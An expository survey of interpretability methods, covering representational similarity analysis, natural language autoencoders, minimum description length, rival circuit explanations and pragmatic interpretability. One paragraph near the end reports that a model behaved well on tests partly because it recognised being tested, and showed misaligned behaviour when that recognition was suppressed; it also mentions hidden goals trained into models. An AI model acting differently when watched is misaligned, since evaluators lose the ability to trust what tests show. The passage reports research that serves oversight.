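Mathematics often describes a high-dimensional object without a picture. A sphere of radius 1 in *d* dimensions is the set of points where

x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d² = 1

This equation works in 4,096 dimensions as well as in three. Setting the last coordinate to zero leaves the equation of a sphere with one fewer dimension, so a slice through the middle of a sphere is always another sphere.

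The description is short because the sphere is regular. A million points scattered at random in 4,096 dimensions have no such equation, so an exact description would have to list about four billion coordinates. Mathematics therefore lets us understand activations in more than three dimensions only when they have some regularity, such as the circle of weekdays.

Researchers can also compare whole populations of units without finding a regular shape or drawing anything. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, compares the distances between activation vectors instead of the vectors themselves. Suppose three networks process the same three photographs:

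| Photograph | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (3, 1) | (5, 0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Truck | (1, 3) | (5, 2, 3) | (2, 0) |
| Cat in a truck | (2, 2) | (5, 1, 2) | (1, 2) |

The networks have different units, and network 2 has one more than the others, so comparing them unit by unit makes little sense. But every network has a distance for each pair of photographs:

| Pair | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
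|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and truck | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.00 |
| Cat and cat in a truck | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| Truck and cat in a truck | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2.24 |

Networks 1 and 2 have identical distances, so their correlation is 1. In network 3, the cat and the truck are the closest pair instead of the farthest, and its correlation with network 1 is −1. With 1,000 photographs, the same method would compare 499,500 distances, and every unit would contribute to each one.

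The result is still a single number that leaves out a lot. Two networks could separate cats from trucks equally well, one by shape and the other by whether there is a road in the background. Their distances might match closely on ordinary photographs, even though the networks would classify a cat on a road differently. The method doesn't favour any unit or direction, but it can't show what the distances are based on.

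### Explanations that language models write

Language models can read and write far more than people can, so they might be able to handle explanations too long for a person. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of language models to put activation vectors into words. The first model receives one vector and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second tries to reproduce the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for getting close to the original.

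For three of Anthropic's Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations. Before this training, when the pairs had been trained only on summaries of the preceding text, the figure was typically 30 to 40%.

The researchers checked whether the descriptions contained a private code. Paraphrasing them, reordering their points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so the second model seems to rely mostly on their ordinary meaning. Cutting the descriptions to two or three sentences made the reconstructions much worse, which is fairly direct evidence that a short summary loses information that a longer text can carry.

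A person can read a 500-token description, but it covers only one activation vector. Describing the vector at every token of a 10,000-token conversation would produce about five million tokens of text. The researchers suggest using other language models to search and summarize the descriptions, but those summaries would also leave information out.

The descriptions also often contain false claims about the input, and further training didn't make them less frequent. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Claims about general themes were more reliable.

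Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that even a perfect reconstruction would show only that a description identifies the activation, not that the description is true. A passport number likewise identifies a person without describing them. If the model that writes the descriptions always wrote the same false sentence for a certain activation, the model that reconstructs activations could learn which activation the sentence stands for.

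They prefer tests in which researchers change something inside the network and check whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran some of these tests. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write a rhyme ending in "rabbit", they edited the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activation. This worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. In another test, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, and the model's choices changed. They take this as evidence that the description had captured the model's belief about what would be rewarded. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation affects the choice, but point out that it could represent the task instructions or a tendency towards one output rather than a belief.

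Tigges and colleagues tested shorter descriptions of neurons, but their test guards better against this problem because a language model had to predict a neuron's values from a description written beforehand. A natural language autoencoder instead writes a new description after receiving each activation.

Another proposal, *scalable end to end interpretability*, is to train an AI assistant to understand the network and tell people only what they need to know. In one version, an encoder reduces the network's activations to a short list of concepts, and a separate decoder answers questions about the network's behaviour using only that list. The post argues that short lists of features are valuable because people can inspect them, not because they solve superposition. This approach could reduce how much a person has to read, but Šekrst and Geld's objection seems to apply here too, because the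 decoder could answer correctly while using a concept in a way that doesn't match its label.

### Explanation as compression

A short explanation is easier to remember than a long one but usually leaves out more. Compression offers a way to weigh brevity against completeness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, connect understanding with finding regularities that allow observations to be described more briefly. They add that compression alone isn't enough, since a zip file is compact but doesn't obviously help anyone understand its contents.

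The principle of minimum description length turns this idea into a score:

total cost = length of the explanation + length of what it fails to predict

Suppose a layer has 1,024 units, each either on or off, and a researcher has recorded a network's yes-or-no answers to 1,024 inputs. Naming one unit or one input takes 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Once its unit is named, a rule that uses one unit takes 2 more bits to specify, because there are four possible rules, such as "yes when the unit is on". Once their units are named, a rule that uses two units takes 4 more bits, and a rule that uses three takes 8.

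The rule "yes when A is on" gives the wrong answer for 20 inputs. The rule "yes when A is on and B is off" is wrong for only one, and adding unit C corrects that one. Each wrong answer adds 10 bits, because the researcher has to list the input as an exception.

| Explanation | Length of the rule | Cost of exceptions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, list every answer | 0 bits | 1,024 bits | 1,024 bits |
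| Unit A | 12 bits | 200 bits | 212 bits |
| Units A and B | 24 bits | 10 bits | 34 bits |
| Units A, B and C | 38 bits | 0 bits | 38 bits |

The one-unit rule is half as long as the two-unit rule, but it needs six times as many bits in total. The three-unit rule is always right but still needs slightly more bits in total than the two-unit rule, because including unit C takes 14 bits and saves only 10.

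The best choice depends on how much the researcher has tested. A sample of 50 inputs would contain about one exception to the one-unit rule. Naming that input would take less than 6 bits, while adding unit B would take 12. With so little data, the one-unit explanation would be the better choice, even though it is wrong about 2% of the time.

The score also gives every exception the same weight. If the two-unit rule's one remaining mistake involved a dangerous request, the researcher should want to include unit C despite the extra 4 bits. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe this problem with edge cases.

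The length of an explanation also depends on what the reader already has. Naming unit A takes 10 bits because everyone with a copy of the network has the same list of units. Specifying a direction with an 8-bit weight for each of the 1,024 units would take 8,192 bits, eight times as many as listing every answer. The direction could still be worth specifying if it explained millions of answers, or if researchers shared a dictionary of directions and used it many times. Similarly, 500 tokens are enough to reconstruct much of an activation only because the model that reads them is a large language model.

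Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise conclude that the best explanation depends on the concepts people already have and on what they want to use the explanation for. They also think this kind of research depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalize to new data. If the conjecture is false, even a long explanation will lose something. Otherwise, people may still need long explanations, but they can avoid the particular losses that come with a single unit or a two-dimensional plot.

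### When many explanations pass the same tests

The simplest explanation isn't necessarily correct. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched for every explanation of some very small networks. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed the exclusive-or (XOR) of two inputs, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that could do the task alone, and found 85 that made no errors. They then tried to interpret each unit in those circuits as a logic gate. Suppose a unit's value is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The unit is an OR gate if a researcher counts both 1 and 2 as "on", but an AND gate if only 2 counts. Choices like this gave an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

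They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for units that could represent the algorithms' intermediate steps. The first checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether the inputs are not both 1, then requires both checks to succeed. The second checks whether only A is 1 and whether only B is 1, then requires either check to succeed.

| A | B | First algorithm: at least one, not both | Second algorithm: only A, only B | Answer |
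|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The researchers tested each way of matching an algorithm to the network by patching the units that supposedly carried a step and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 matches that passed every test, including some for each algorithm.

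The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but no network in the size experiment had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

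Some of this variety may come from the networks themselves. In the vote on cats, for example, any two of the three units form a working circuit. All three circuits are real, and a full explanation would include the redundancy. The competing algorithms are a bigger problem, because they are conflicting accounts of what the network computes on the way to its answer.

Preferring the shortest explanation would not resolve that disagreement. The two XOR algorithms each have two checks and a final step, so neither is clearly shorter. Even if one were, the networks might not use it, because they were trained only to give correct answers. Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity didn't identify a single explanation in their experiments, and ask why a quite different explanation should be rejected for having one extra node. An explanation's length also depends on which operations count as a single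 step. If "exactly one" counts as a single step, one step describes the whole network, but that description leaves out how the network carries it out.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi want the steps of an explanation to match the network's own steps, not just its outputs. The patching tests were meant to check this, but rival explanations still passed. Stricter tests might rule out more of them, for example by requiring an explanation to account for all the network's internal states. It is unclear how far the results apply to language models, which are much larger and learn many tasks at once. Méloux and colleagues accept this limit, but say anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models needs to show why.

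### Are prediction and control enough?

Researchers could accept an explanation that lets them predict and control the network, without needing to find the one correct explanation. Méloux and colleagues describe this as the pragmatic option. Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted a similar approach. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes it as a move away from complete reverse engineering and towards work that researchers can test on today's models.

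Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* takes its main example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it had become better at recognizing when it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They had found the direction by comparing one pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The researchers understood little of what was happening inside the model, but they needed only a single direction to show that the earlier result was misleading.

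Leo Gao answers that a method that works for unknown reasons can stop working without warning. Gao compares relying on such a method to fixing a program by changing settings until the problem goes away. Researchers who understand why a method works have a better chance of knowing whether it will work on future models, which may be very different. Gao reports some progress towards that understanding in models trained to be sparse, where circuits with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels can explain a behaviour. But Gao says that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests, and that full understanding may be impossible.

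A forum post titled *the pragmatic interpretability trap* raises a different concern. If only improvements in a measured result count, researchers will drop work that teaches them how a model works but doesn't beat a simpler method. Google DeepMind partly anticipates this objection by allowing tasks that test understanding, such as finding a hidden goal that other researchers trained into a model, or predicting the result of an intervention.

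The choice of predictions then matters a lot. A researcher who thought that Llama-3.1-8B rotates a circle of months could have correctly predicted many of its answers to calendar questions. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues showed that this explanation was wrong by patching activations from those questions into ordinary sums.
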